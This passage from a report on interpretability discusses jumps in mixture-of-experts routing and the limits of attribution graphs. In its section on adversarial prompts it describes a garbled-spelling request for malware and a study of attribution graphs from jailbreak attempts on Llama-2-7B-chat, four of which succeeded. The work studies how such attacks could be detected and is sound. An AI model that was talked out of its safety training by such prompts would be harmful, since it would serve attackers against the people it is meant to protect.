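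Gibaru and Nyiri give an example with two experts and one input z. The first expert handles positive inputs and outputs z + 1, while the second handles negative inputs and outputs 2z − 1. At z = −0.001 the output is −1.002 and the slope is 2, so the gradient predicts that moving to z = 0.001 will raise the output by 0.004. The actual increase is 2.003. The gradient is undefined at the boundary, z = 0.

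When the router selects several experts, switching one of them changes only part of the output. Suppose expert a is about to lose its place to expert b. Their scores are equal at that moment, so b takes over a's weight w and the output jumps by

w × (E_b − E_a)

where E_a and E_b are the two experts' outputs. The weight is at most 1/k, because a has the lowest score of the k selected experts. A router that selects more experts therefore tends to produce smaller jumps.

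Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, measured such a jump in an image classifier that selects 4 of 32 experts. They chose a point with a large jump and moved its internal representation across the boundary in ever smaller steps, but the difference in output did not shrink to zero. They also proved that a representation that drifts at random will eventually reach a boundary. If the typical drift in any direction equals the distance to the nearest boundary, the chance that the representation has crossed one is at least 32%.

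Their remedy is to bring in additional experts gradually as their scores approach the cutoff, which makes the output continuous. With about half an extra expert per token on average, this also slightly lowered a small language model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next word) on test text, from 35.5 to 34.4. The smoothing would also make explanations more stable, but only for models that use it when they run, because a model trained with smoothing and then run without it still has the jumps.

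Switches are common in practice. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two programs, one for generating text and one for training, that processed the same text with the same weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The programs differ only in details such as the order in which they add numbers, which affects rounding, yet about 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

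Most of these switches had little effect. The average KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a model without experts. But tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the model with experts. When Ma and colleagues made the training program reuse the other program's choices of experts, both measures fell nearly to Qwen3-8B's level.

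An explanation computed after the model has answered may therefore describe experts that never processed the token. Some developers already record the router's choices of experts and replay them, because mismatched experts can make training unstable. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that can do this for entire conversations, and the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change for stable training among those specific to models with experts. Replay would ensure that an explanation describes the right experts, but it also fixes the router's choice, so the explanation would not show that a slightly different prompt would have gone to other experts.

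### Unusual and adversarial prompts

An attribution graph can fail on the prompts that an overseer most wants to understand. Ameisen and colleagues used garbled spelling to ask a model for malicious software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. They point out that the features had learned to represent typical text, which this prompt did not resemble.

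Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, looked for signs of a successful attack by comparing attribution graphs from Llama-2-7B-chat. They used 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless request and an attempt to get around the model's safety training. Four of the attempts succeeded. For each pair, the researchers calculated four measures of how much the two graphs differed, then checked whether any measure was linked to success.

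Three of the four measures, including the number of features the attack suppressed, had no significant link to success. The fourth, the change in the strength of the main paths through the graph, had a correlation of 0.46 with success (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). This is weak evidence, because there were only four successes and four measures to choose from. The two prompts in a pair could also be about unrelated subjects, which would change the graph whether or not the attack worked.

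In a clearer intervention test, Wagle and colleagues switched off the three features ranked most important in each of four successful attacks, and all four attacks still worked. They conclude that the vulnerability is spread over many pathways, which is plausible, but the graphs may also have ranked the wrong features highest. They write in the abstract that targeted interventions made the model more robust, which does not match this result.

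### Use in assessments

These graphs will need less manual work before they are useful for assessments. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand. *ADAG* (2026) automates part of this work by having a language model describe groups of nodes, and applies the method to harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B.

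Anthropic, which developed the tools, has released an open-source library for building the graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Independent replication is valuable for assessing explanations because a developer has an interest in what they show about its own model.

These studies examined models that were already public or built for experiments, and none shows that a graph has changed a decision about whether to release a model. An assessor could still use a graph to choose which features to change and which prompts to try, then base the assessment on how the original model responds when its attention and routing are free to change.
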